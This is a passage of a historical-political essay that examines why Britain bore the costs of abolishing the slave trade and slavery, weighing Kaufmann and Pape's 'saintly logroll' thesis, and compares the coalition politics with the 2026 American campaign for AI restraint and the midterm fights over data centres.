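A government might accept a loss of trade to gain something it valued more. *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the historian Robin Blackburn's review of Richard Huzzey's book *Freedom Burning*, gives several such reasons for 1807. After the humiliating loss of the American colonies, reformers in the British ruling class came to see abolition as a fitting aim for the empire. By 1807 Parliament knew that the United States Congress would probably end slave imports the following year, and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. Abolition also gave the government a noble war aim against Napoleon, which helped it outflank the peace societies and rally a war-weary public.

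All of this is plausible, but a state that gives up income to be admired has still given up the income. It also gains admiration only if enough people already think the practice it is giving up is wrong, so the prestige explanation needs the moral belief it is supposed to replace. Wartime morale is closer to a material interest, since it can help win a war. But the war with Napoleon ended in 1815, and Britain kept suppressing the slave trade for another half century.

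Others have suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas. According to Hurst Publishers' *Remembering Abolition*, the lawyer James Stephen persuaded the prime minister, William Pitt, that abolition could be used against France, because Britain could claim a right to search ships on the Atlantic if the slave trade were illegal. French and American observers later suspected a similar motive.

Stephen may have believed this, or he may have been telling a wartime prime minister what he wanted to hear. Either way, the argument explains little of what followed. Pitt never made an abolition bill a government measure, and he died before Parliament passed the Acts of 1806 and 1807. During the war the navy could seize enemy slave ships anyway, and after the peace a British court held that the navy had no general right to search foreign ones. Britain then spent decades trying to pay or pressure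 other countries into granting search rights, which were mostly limited to suspected slavers. Senior admirals were still complaining in 1849–50 that the African squadron took resources from more important missions, which suggests that the patrols were not adding to British sea power.

The case for an imperial motive is stronger in the later decades. Blackburn reports that Huzzey traces how the antislavery campaign and British expansion in Africa came to support each other. Huzzey describes a "complex network of interests and agendas" in which people could sincerely hold both aims. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* records that British forces captured Lagos in 1851. Britain annexed it ten years later.

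Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain's West African bases had almost no use apart from the campaign, since they lay thousands of miles from the sea routes that mattered. Lagos was the first acquisition with much economic promise. The bases became useful in the 1880s, when European states were dividing up Africa, but nobody could have foreseen that in 1807 or, they think, even in 1860. This argument is convincing for 1807 but less so for 1860, when Britain was about to annex Lagos, which its forces had already captured. More than two thirds of the campaign's sixty years had passed before that capture, so hopes of an African empire can explain at most the last part of the campaign.

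A narrower selfish motive, protecting British planters from competition, better fits Britain's treatment of foreign slavers. Once Britain had stopped supplying slaves to its own planters, they had good reason to want their competitors cut off too, and Williams noted that they supported tough action against foreign slave traders. Kaufmann and Pape answer that by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press other countries hard, the planters had no political influence left, and almost everyone else in Britain stood to pay more for tropical goods if Cuba and Brazil ran short of labour. The timing, which Kaufmann and Pape do not mention, also counts against this motive. The planters had between 35 and 56 firm supporters in the Commons in the mid-1820s but only 12 to 19 in 1833. If their interests had driven the suppression campaign, it should have been strongest in the 1820s and then faded, but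 it intensified as their support fell.

### What the votes on the patrols can tell us

Most participants in this debate infer motives from who gained and who lost, but Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan looked at how members of Parliament voted. Their article *The Long Campaign* (*Explorations in Economic History*, 2025) combines new archival data on the navy's patrols with an analysis of the votes on ending them. Votes let researchers compare MPs who had similar economic interests but different beliefs. The blog Marginal Revolution reports that Gwee and Tan found ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, to be the dominant factor in support for the patrols. The blog's author, who normally looks for interests behind political decisions, was persuaded in this case but added that doing good and prospering were no doubt correlated.

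This is probably the best evidence that Britain kept the patrols going out of conviction. Further evidence is that the navy kept ships off West Africa even during the Opium and Crimean wars. These included steamships, which were then advanced and expensive, and Britain got no direct economic benefit from the deployment.

It is hard to infer MPs' motives from these votes. In the best-known one, in 1850, the MP William Hutt moved to end the patrols and lost. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, had told his party that he would resign if the motion passed, so an MP who cared nothing for Africans might have voted for the patrols to save the government. The threat cannot have decided every MP's vote, because the patrols split the Liberals down the middle, as a speaker at History Reclaimed's webinar emphasised. Defenders of the squadron also argued that Britain had identified itself with the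 cause for so long that giving up would damage its reputation, and it is hard to tell how much of that argument was principle rather than pride.

An MP could also vote against the patrols because he hated the slave trade. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, the main abolitionist organisation by then, opposed the use of gunboats. It wanted peaceful trade with African nations and pointed out that the squadron was failing to stop the traffic. Depending on how a study classifies MPs who agreed with the Society, it could understate the role of moral belief or misjudge whether that belief led MPs to support or oppose the patrols.

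The larger limitation is that Gwee and Tan's result concerns only the motive for the patrols, the smallest item in Kaufmann and Pape's table at 0.05 percent of national income a year. It makes a moral motive for the 1807 ban and for emancipation more believable, but different Parliaments made those decisions, with different interests at stake.

### What Britons knew, and who paid

In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned Parliament against the slave trade. They expected abolition to lose them exports to Africa, but wrote that they wanted it anyway because the trade was inhumane. This is the clearest case of people asking for a policy they thought would cost them business. Kaufmann and Pape infer that many of the other artisans and manufacturers who petitioned also expected to lose business, which is reasonable, though the others did not say so as plainly. Kaufmann and Pape also point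 out that Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, replaced a well-known defender of the trade with a pro-abolition MP in 1806, but voters can change their MP for many reasons.

Anyone who followed politics would have heard the case against abolition. Dumas (2012) describes how Britain's anti-abolitionists published defences of the slave trade and slavery, argued for both in Parliament and formed committees to produce propaganda. Abolitionist leaders usually played down the cost of each new step, while their opponents played it up. People with no stake tended to be pessimistic about the cost too.

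People in power also thought the sugar colonies were valuable. Petley (2015) recounts in *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition* that when Admiral Nelson chased a French fleet to the Caribbean in June 1805, he was "in a thousand fears for Jamaica" and thought Napoleon would be happy to attack the island. Even if Williams was right that the colonies were failing, the politicians who voted in 1807 could have believed they were giving up something valuable.

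Parliament knew in 1833 that compensating the slave owners would cost £20 million. According to projections at the time, this would require raising every tax by 4 percent of its existing level for ten years. On government revenue of about £50 million, the increase came to £2 million a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of national income. Taxes were already high because of the war debt, and both MPs and popular agitators were demanding cuts. William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' former leader in Parliament, thanked God on his deathbed that he had seen the day when "England is willing to give twenty millions sterling for the abolition of slavery".

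The taxpayers of the 1830s didn't have to pay the full cost, because the government borrowed the money. Blackburn adds that the government raised the duty on sugar to help fund the scheme. Leaving a loan to later generations is weaker evidence of sacrifice than paying at once, but Parliament certainly knew that the policy was expensive.

So Britain meets the condition about awareness, which requires only a vague sense that there is a cost. It is less clear that Britons knew they were giving up anything like 1.8 percent of national income. They could see the costs of the patrols, the compensation and the higher price of sugar, which together make up 0.38 percent in Kaufmann and Pape's table. The Treasury could also see that it was collecting less customs revenue, another 0.08 percent. The rest was trade that did not take place, so it never appeared as an expense. The Sheffield cutlers foresaw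 some of that loss in their own business. Kaufmann and Pape cite no contemporary who tried to add up the total.

The abolitionists paid part of the cost themselves. Their core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists), mostly middle-class townspeople. They paid taxes and bought sugar, and some owned or worked for firms that traded with Africa or the West Indies. They gained political influence from the campaign, but little money. Free trade was the only reform they wanted that promised large economic benefits, and it conflicted with antislavery because it would let in cheap slave-grown sugar.

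Kaufmann and Pape infer all this from the Dissenters' class and occupations, and do not estimate what the average abolitionist household lost. The cost also fell on many people who had no say. Even after the electoral reform of 1832, only one adult man in seven could vote, while everyone who bought sugar paid the higher price. Working-class radicals objected to paying taxes to compensate rich planters. Britain meets the condition about who pays because the campaign's supporters did not exempt themselves, but Parliament and a small electorate accepted the cost on behalf of the country.

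### One decision at a time

Britain's loss of nearly 2 percent of national income for sixty years was the sum of many decisions by different governments. No Parliament voted for the total, and in several of these decisions the people deciding expected the cost to be smaller or shorter-lived than it was.

When Wilberforce moved for immediate abolition on 2 April 1792, the home secretary, Henry Dundas, added the word "gradually" to the motion, as Mullen (2021) describes in *Henry Dundas*. The Commons passed the amended motion, but the Lords shelved it.

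By the time Parliament banned the trade in 1807, abolitionists were predicting that other nations would quickly follow. The largest costs of the ban arose because they did not. If they had, the British colonies' competitors would have faced the same shortage of labour, much of the loss in sugar would not have occurred, and Britain would have had little need for a naval squadron to suppress the trade.

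Supporters of the ban also expected it to end slavery without any further law. They thought planters who could not buy new slaves would take better care of the ones they had. The planters did not, and the abolitionists were slow to respond. History of Parliament describes the antislavery movement as moribund for much of the fifteen years after the ban. Thomas Fowell Buxton, Wilberforce's successor as leader in the Commons, first proposed gradual emancipation in May 1823, when it was still "far from practicable". An MP who voted for the ban in 1807 had therefore not agreed to free the slaves or to pay their owners £20 million.

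The forecasts of 1833 were not much better. Parliament expected apprenticeship to prepare slaves for freedom over several years, but by 1836–37 it was failing because owners treated their apprentices no better than before and the apprentices would no longer work under coercion. Abolitionists had also hoped that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves did, but by the early 1840s it was clear that they could not.

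This weakens the idea that Britain knowingly accepted a cost of 1.8 percent. But the later decisions are better evidence of a knowing sacrifice than the early ones, because by then the optimistic forecasts had publicly proved wrong. Britain could have reversed course, as France did when it restored slavery in 1802 after abolishing it in the 1790s. It could also have followed the United States, which banned slave imports into its own territory but did little about the rest of the trade. Instead, Britain added ships, treaties and threats each time the campaign fell short.

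The clearest test came in the 1840s. In 1848 the Commons appointed a select committee under Hutt to examine whether the suppression campaign was working. Traders were then shipping more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa, only slightly fewer than at the peak in the 1780s. Parliament therefore had good reason to think the patrols were failing when it voted in 1850 to keep them.

However, the squadron Parliament voted to keep probably cost less than 0.3 percent of national income even in its most expensive years. Kaufmann and Pape list three main attempts in Parliament to reverse antislavery policy. Two concerned the duties on foreign sugar, and the third was Hutt's motion. None would have reopened the British slave trade or brought back slavery in the colonies. The patrols needed ships and money every year, so MPs had regular chances to ask whether they were worth it. MPs did not need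 to vote again on the lost trade, which accounts for most of the 1.8 percent.

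## How a committed minority got the state to pay

Few of the MPs who voted for these costs were convinced abolitionists. Before 1806 Wilberforce could usually count on about thirty committed supporters in the Commons, whom others mockingly called the Saints, and a few bishops in the Lords. The three largest Dissenting denominations, the Methodists, Congregationalists and Baptists, made up about 3.5 percent of the adult population in 1807.

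Kaufmann and Pape attribute the minority's success to what they call a *saintly logroll*. In an ordinary logroll, two factions vote for each other's favourite bills. The Saints had nothing to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. A party that allied with them took on the cost of their programme and gained only a better reputation or the votes of people who cared about slavery. Kaufmann and Pape therefore have to explain both why the activists accepted high costs and why rulers who did not share their cause adopted it.

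### Why the Dissenters would pay

Most Britons had thought slavery immoral for decades, but before the early 1780s there was no significant support for doing anything about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says he thinks it is normal for people to hold a value without acting on it. He compares this to eating meat, which people keep doing even though they know it is cruel.

The Dissenters acted because they thought slavery endangered them and their country. Many believed that sins were connected, so that tolerating slavery abroad would corrupt institutions at home. They also had their own grievances against those institutions, because the law made them pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its chapels, and barred them from the universities and various public offices. In the West Indies, planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries while the colonial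 clergy looked on, and the Church itself owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Baptists and Methodists saw the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy as a single system of arbitrary power.

Most Dissenters also believed in a God who punished nations as well as individuals. In the 1783 pamphlet that began mass agitation, Quakers asked whether so great an iniquity could go unpunished, and many people saw the loss of the American colonies that year as a punishment already begun. In 1807 James Stephen told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the sources of God's anger. To people who believed the nation's survival was at stake, the price of sugar hardly mattered. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, had written in 1774 that if no one but slaves could work the tropics, "it were better that all those islands should remain uncultivated forever".

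Kaufmann and Pape think it is essential that campaigners believe their own country is corrupt. A state that pays for a moral cause becomes weaker relative to its rivals. People who think their country is basically just will want to preserve its strength, both to defend what it has achieved and to do good later. Some British conservatives who thought slavery immoral opposed abolition for this reason. People who think their country doesn't yet deserve to be safe find this argument much less persuasive.

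One objection is that this makes the Dissenters look self-interested. Wikisum's *Kaufman and Pape*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, points out that divine punishment is a cost like any other, and that attacking slavery was a way for Dissenters to attack their political opponents. But nobody fears punishment for slavery without first believing that it is a sin. The Dissenters were still paying money to avoid a non-material danger, which is all that Kaufmann and Pape's definition requires. Kaufmann and Pape accept that the Dissenters were not acting purely for strangers. They suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never enough to make a society pay this much, and that such policies are most likely as part of a programme to reform the activists' own country.

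### 1807: the cheapest reform to concede

The abolitionists organised the first mass petitions in British politics. In 1788 they sent Parliament 102 petitions with more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519 with about 390,000 signatures, or just under a fifth of all adult men. Contemporaries noticed that more people had signed than had voted for the Parliament that received the petitions.

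The French Revolution then set the campaign back by more than a decade. France abolished slavery, British republicans all supported abolition, and conservatives came to associate any reform with revolution. The Commons narrowly defeated abolition bills six times between 1795 and 1805.

Conservatives could not refuse every reform forever, as Pitt had pointed out in 1795. The public was also demanding a wider franchise, limits on the king's power, equal rights for Catholics and Dissenters, and relief for the poor. Most of these would have taken power away from the people who ran the country. But abolition would hurt only planters and some merchants, a small group, and most of its effects would be overseas. It also let conservatives appear responsive to the public and helped them separate respectable reformers from radicals.

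By 1806 the prospects for abolition had improved. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, so abolition now looked patriotic, and the victory at Trafalgar had made Britain safer. After Pitt died in January, a coalition dominated by the Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two aristocratic parties, took office under Lord Grenville. By Kaufmann and Pape's account, this government was determined to pass abolition, although they sometimes credit the Tory elite with the decision. The Tories mainly let it through, which mattered because they had an overwhelming majority in the Lords.

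The fall of Grenville's government supports the idea that abolition was the least threatening reform. Within weeks of ending the country's slave trade, the government fell over a failed attempt to give Catholics equal rights, which the king opposed.

### 1833: Dissenters get the vote

Abolitionists could still pressure governments after 1807. In 1814 they collected a record 750,000 signatures, which forced the government to press for a general ban in the peace negotiations at Vienna, though it won few useful concessions. Emancipation was harder because it meant taking away what the law treated as property.

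The Great Reform Act of 1832 increased Dissenters' electoral influence by giving the vote to many middle-class townspeople. Dissenters were only about 6 percent of the adult population by the mid-1830s but about 21 percent of the new electorate. Where historians can identify their votes in 1830 and 1832, Dissenters favoured the Whigs by margins from 70–30 to 97–3. With Dissenters at that share of the electorate, such margins would add 8 to 20 percentage points to the Whigs' lead in the whole vote.

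The abolitionists used this power methodically. By 1831 they had 1,300 local societies. At the 1832 election an antislavery journal listed the candidates who had pledged to support emancipation and those it considered irredeemable, and between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won. After the 1831 slave revolt in Jamaica, planter militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. This disgusted much of the British public, which also helped the abolitionists.

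The new Parliament was slow to act, although the Whigs and their allies held nearly five hundred seats. The government set a date for a bill only after Buxton threatened to introduce his own motion. In May 1833 the abolitionists delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain, and more than three hundred delegates marched to Downing Street.

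Parliament agreed to free the slaves only if their owners were paid. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could legitimately own a person, but upper-class MPs did not want to set a precedent for taking any property without compensation, which could have threatened their own wealth.

### After 1835: narrow margins

From 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties' shares of the national vote ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points, less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. A 16-point gap would close if 8 percent of voters, or about two in five Dissenters, switched sides, and a 4-point gap would close if about one in ten Dissenters did. Seats do not follow votes exactly, but a government that lost the Dissenters' support could easily lose office.

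The threat depended on the abolitionists' willingness to desert the Whigs, whom they supported on most other questions. They showed that willingness in 1841, when Lord Melbourne's Whig government proposed to stop taxing foreign sugar more heavily than colonial sugar, which would have let in sugar grown by slaves. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took the abolitionists' side, thirty-three Whig MPs abandoned their own government, and it fell. The abolitionists lost the same fight five years later, but in the meantime both parties had seen that opposing them could bring down a government.

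Governments of both parties therefore usually gave way. They added ships, pressed other countries harder, and in 1840 appointed an abolitionist as consul-general in Havana. They also supported Buxton's armed expedition up the Niger in 1841–42, which was meant to civilise a region used by slave traders and ended in heavy loss of life, mostly from disease. There was usually no organised opposing movement to make refusal attractive.

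### When such alliances form

Kaufmann and Pape conclude from these decisions that three factors make a saintly logroll more likely. The first is the rulers' insecurity, since a party afraid of losing power has more reason to bargain. The second is how much legitimacy the rulers would gain by adopting the cause, which depends on how popular its moral arguments are and whether it answers the particular charges people are making against the rulers. The third is whether the activists can ally with more than one major party. A movement near the political centre can play the parties off against each other, while one tied to a single party cannot credibly threaten to leave.

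They add that rulers are more likely to adopt a programme that does not upset the balance of political or economic power at home. Abolition threatened that balance in the United States, where slaveholders had far more wealth and political power than the West India planters ever had in Britain. Ending slavery by law would have required a constitutional amendment that the slave states could block, so only a war could defeat the slaveholders.

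Because the theory rests on Britain alone, Kaufmann and Pape suggest testing it on other cases, including the Dutch and British efforts to end the burning of widows and the Allies' decision not to bomb Auschwitz. Their own account of France fits the theory badly. France freed its slaves in 1848 in a surge of revolutionary idealism, not because antislavery organisations had mobilised voters, so a state can act without an alliance of this kind.

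Kaufmann and Pape may also understate foreign influence. They say that transnational campaigning played virtually no role, though they acknowledge that Wesley borrowed from a book by the American Quaker Anthony Benezet, and that two American Quakers were the first to petition Parliament, in 1783. Brown gives events across the Atlantic a larger role. He argues that before the American Revolution the British Empire kept a kind of conspiracy of silence about slavery, because everyone except the slaves benefited from it. The quarrel between Britain and the colonies broke the silence, because each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery. This makes the movement's origins less purely British than Kaufmann and Pape suggest, though it doesn't contradict their claim that foreign campaigners failed to sway British politicians.

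The explanation is weakest for the later decades. From 1821 the Foreign Office had a slave trade department, and committed abolitionists held senior posts in government, so antislavery policy could continue partly out of routine. Kaufmann and Pape mention this, along with national prestige, but rank both below the Dissenting vote. The 1850 vote on the patrols is hard to reconcile with that ranking. The main abolitionist society opposed the patrols, so the MPs who kept them were not simply obeying organised abolitionists, although many ordinary Dissenters may have disagreed with the society. Burroughs calls the state's commitment to suppression "waning but unbroken", as one would expect of a policy that had become a habit. Gwee and Tan's voting study suggests that conviction still mattered as well.

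Electoral pressure explains the decisions of 1833 and the early 1840s well. By 1850 the policy depended less on such pressure, because officials and ministers were already committed.

### Who would pay for AI restraint

The movement for AI restraint is much smaller than British abolitionism was. About 68,000 people signed the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, close to the number who signed the first British petitions in 1788, when Britain had only about two million adult men. To match the share of men who signed the petitions of 1791–92, a campaign in the United States today would need roughly 26 million men to sign. The comparison is a little unfair, because a public statement can be influential with a few famous signatories, whereas a petition to Parliament depended mainly on how many people signed it.

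In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling the AI developer Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's newsletter. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Such a broad list shows that many people distrust Anthropic, but the accelerationists presumably signed for reasons other than wanting less AI.

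Dissenters helped pay for abolition, and supporters of AI restraint would likewise give up the same growth and new medicines as everyone else. Their motive is in one way easier to explain, since they think restraint would save their own lives. But belief in AI risk depends on estimates that can change, and people who think the danger is smaller may not want to give up those benefits. Methodists believed slavery was a sin regardless of any forecast, and their congregations reinforced that belief every week.

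The two campaigns are also funded differently. Dissenters supplied almost all the funds and organisation for abolition, whereas the best-funded American network favouring stricter AI rules, Public First, has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million, and that the company has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it is spent on elections. Public First wants stronger safeguards, not a halt. A lasting ban on more capable systems would destroy much of the expected business of Anthropic, its largest backer, so the campaign might lose this money if it sought one.

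### Whether AI decides votes

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a major issue. The clearest test of AI safety as a voting issue was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, spent against him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much for him.

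Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The primary therefore doesn't show that voters rejected safety, but it also gives no evidence that people who care about it can decide an election. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). His win shows that a candidate can defy the industry and still be elected, but not that voters who care about AI safety decided the race.

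Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, had a much stronger effect. In November voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after calling for a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, published an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

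Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring faster AI adoption. That figure means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Republicans did badly overall, and AI was not most voters' main concern. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else. A small share of voters can decide a close race, as it did in Britain, but only if those voters would change sides over AI.

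The voters who backed restrictions also had very different motives from the Dissenters. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that they were worried about electricity costs and local control. British abolitionists accepted higher sugar prices for their cause, whereas many Americans opposed data centres to avoid higher electricity prices. The vote is good evidence that people will obstruct AI when they think it costs them money, but poor evidence that they would give up money to stop it.

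Brown argues that antislavery became a movement because very different groups found it useful for their own purposes. People worried about their electricity bills could likewise help to slow AI without believing that it threatens humanity. But they might be satisfied if AI companies paid for their own power or built somewhere else, and neither change would do much to stop superintelligence.

### Working with both parties

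The American parties are unusually close on AI safety. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 for AI sceptics to 5 for boosters, and found the party averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. In 2025 opposition from both parties twice defeated attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws, according to the news site NOTUS. Public First Action, the network's non-profit, announced $15 million in July 2026 to support a dozen Republicans in Congress, reports Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The two rival networks both helped Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Leading the Future had funded a committee supporting him, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026), and Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws.

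The parties are far apart only on data centres, where Republicans in Congress average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres in 2026. If restraint becomes known mainly as opposition to data centres, it will gain votes but may become a Democratic cause. Kaufmann and Pape's example of this problem is the American anti-abortion movement, which they thought came closest to the British abolitionists in numbers and commitment. It could not form a saintly logroll because Democrats preferred to deal with moderate Republicans.

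Like abolition, restricting data centres has the political advantage of addressing a complaint voters are already making. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", because voters saw builders getting tax breaks while their own bills rose. Limiting data centres would address that complaint more directly and obviously than banning superintelligence.

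### Costs that fall at home

AI restraint meets the condition about economic power at home least well. Britain's rulers could give up the slave trade without threatening their own position, because the planters were a small group whose wealth lay overseas. The leading AI companies, and many of their investors and employees, are in the United States. The Trump administration has treated the industry as central to economic growth, and in August 2026 the president wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". A US government that stopped AI development would be acting against some of the country's richest companies and people whose savings depend on their shares.

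The industry's record in elections is nevertheless poor. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the midterms. In the South Carolina Senate race, two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". But Stan notes that most Republicans supported by either network lost, so these defeats partly reflect a bad year for the party. Groups favouring safety rules had also spent more by June, nearly $28 million against $22 million by groups favouring lighter regulation, according to Fortune (2026).

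A group can lose elections and still influence policy. The West India interest had only about twenty to thirty-six firm supporters in the Commons before 1807, but it delayed abolition for nearly two decades because other conservatives sympathised with property owners and thought the colonies valuable to the empire. AI companies can appeal to similar sympathies, and they have also had the president's support.

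A ban limited to superintelligence would be easier to pass than a general halt, because companies could go on selling their existing AI, just as the 1807 Act let planters keep the slaves they had. But the companies' investors have paid for the systems they expect to come next, and would probably fight the ban as hard as the planters fought the loss of new slaves.

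## What Britain would not give up: cheap sugar and slave-grown cotton

In 1841 abolitionists helped bring down a government that wanted to let in slave-grown sugar, but Parliament let it in five years later. Slave-grown cotton, a much bigger business, came into Britain freely throughout this period, and no government tried to stop it.

### The duties on foreign sugar

Britain taxed all imported sugar, but taxed foreign sugar so heavily that hardly anyone in Britain bought it. From 1840 to early 1845, the duty per hundredweight (112 pounds) was 25 shillings on colonial sugar and 66 shillings on foreign sugar (Absell 2025, *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*). That was about 2.7 pence a pound on colonial sugar and 7 pence on foreign sugar, when a pound of sugar cost around 8.5 pence in the shops. British merchants still imported Cuban and Brazilian sugar, but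 resold it in continental Europe.

The higher duty on foreign sugar predated emancipation and was meant to protect colonial planters. After 1833 it also kept out slave-grown sugar, because free workers or apprentices now grew colonial sugar, while slaves still grew much of the cheapest foreign sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the duties cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year. Over the eleven years to 1846, that comes to £55 million to £60 million, nearly three times what Parliament paid the slave owners in compensation. In 1846 Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition to free trade in sugar, put the total at only £24 million, which is still more than the compensation.

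Opposition to slavery explains only part of this cost. Until November 1844 the high duty also applied to foreign sugar grown by free workers, for instance in Java and the Philippines. Taxing that sugar so heavily makes sense as protection for planters but not as opposition to slavery. Robert Peel's government then cut the duty on free-grown foreign sugar to 36 shillings, and four months later to 23, while the duty on slave-grown sugar stayed above 60. Britain therefore had a tariff aimed specifically at slavery for less than two years, from November 1844 to August 1846.

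The Whig proposal of 1841 covered grain and timber as well as sugar. Ministers wanted to argue about free trade and the budget, but the debate became almost entirely about the slave trade. Abolitionists said that buying Cuban and Brazilian sugar would increase the demand for slaves there, damage Britain's own free colonies and undermine its demands on other governments. Peel, then in opposition, took their side, and the government fell.

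Sugar became scarcer in the years around this vote. West Indian supply was on average 26 percent lower between the end of apprenticeship in 1838 and 1850. India and Mauritius made up the shortfall, but the price in Britain still rose to a twenty-year high. Newspapers had complained for years about what the duties cost the working class. Kaufmann and Pape say that 1846 was the only time in the later campaign when abolitionists faced mass mobilisation against them.

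Lord John Russell became prime minister that summer and moved to equalise the sugar duties. Bentinck replied that this would greatly stimulate the slave trade, and that almost every Englishman would cheerfully pay an extra penny a pound to prevent it. The Commons sided with Russell by 265 votes to 135, with both Whigs and Tories in the majority. In August the duty on slave-grown sugar fell from 63 shillings to 21, compared with 14 for colonial sugar. Parliament closed the remaining gap in stages by 1854.

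### Did the free traders expect slavery to lose?

Only some supporters of the 1846 Act thought they were choosing cheap sugar over the slaves. They accepted that it would encourage the slave trade but thought the benefits to British workers and the Treasury outweighed this. Others said that continental Europe would eat the slave-grown sugar if Britain did not. A smaller group, by then including Peel, argued that open competition was the best way to destroy slavery. They reasoned that if free workers could grow sugar more cheaply than slaves, slave owners elsewhere would eventually have to copy Britain and give up slavery.

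Huzzey's *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010) takes this group seriously. It describes the sugar question as a contest between two kinds of antislavery thought rather than a defeat of abolitionism by free trade. One side believed that slavery was inefficient as well as wrong, while the other believed that it could be profitable and that its punishment came from outside the market. The Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) makes the related point that the decline of the abolitionist societies after emancipation does not prove that public feeling against slavery declined too.

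Many of the free traders probably did believe that free labour would outcompete slave labour, but the West Indian experience since emancipation was already evidence against it. MPs who had opened the market on that belief had a reason to close it again if free labour lost. Sir Edward Buxton gave them the chance in May 1850. The Spectator's *Postscript* reported his motion that it was "unjust and impolitic" to expose free-grown colonial sugar to unrestricted competition from slave-trading countries. The equalisation went ahead, but the colonies were growing more sugar in 1849 than in 1846, so opening the market did not yet look like a complete failure.

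### More sugar and more slaves

Absell estimates that the lower duties raised British sugar consumption by between 31 and 43 percent, and that more than half of the benefit to consumers came from Brazil and Cuba. One London institution paid 8.5 pence a pound for sugar in 1840 and 4.5 pence in 1848, according to its accounts. The chancellor, Charles Wood, had predicted that revenue from sugar would rise by 27 percent, but it fell.

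Britain as a whole gained almost nothing. Absell estimates that its overall gains from the sugar trade changed by between −0.15 and +0.05 percentage points of income, because the loss from shrinking trade with the West Indies cancelled out the gain from trade with the slave economies. The estimate compares the years before and after the Act, so it includes anything else that affected the West Indies at the time. But it gives no sign that the old duties had been holding back the British economy.

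It is uncertain how much equalising the sugar duties increased the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape say that slave exports from West Africa rose above 78,000 a year in the late 1840s, despite the patrols, largely because Britain had equalised the duties. But the MP William Hutt later told the Commons that exports were nearly 30,000 in 1842, 55,000 in 1843, 76,000 in 1846 and 84,000 in 1847. By his figures, most of the increase came before the new duties took effect in August 1846. Hutt attributed the low point of 1842 to a commercial depression and to Cuban and Brazilian officials who, unusually, were enforcing their own bans. In 1843 commerce recovered and those officials left office.

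There is better evidence for a smaller effect. Absell finds that slave imports into Bahia and Pernambuco, in Brazil's sugar-growing north-east, were 994 a year higher in 1846–51 than in 1840–45. He also gives a total difference of 12,780, which conflicts with that figure because it would be about 2,100 a year. Either would be a small part of a trade of 78,000. The effect on Cuba is harder to judge because a hurricane in 1846 cut its sugar exports and slave imports for several years. The Act certainly gave Brazilian and Cuban planters a better market and probably helped keep the slave trade large after 1846, but it did not cause most of the recovery.

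### The vote on the squadron

Hutt used these figures on 19 March 1850, when he asked the Commons to release Britain from the treaties that obliged it to keep a squadron off Africa. Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official record, records his argument that no government had ever suppressed a really profitable trade by force. Napoleon had failed to keep British goods out of Europe, and Britain had not stopped silk smuggling. The slave trade, he said, offered larger gains than any other trade ever had. The patrols also made the voyage crueller, because captains crammed captives into small, fast ships to avoid capture.

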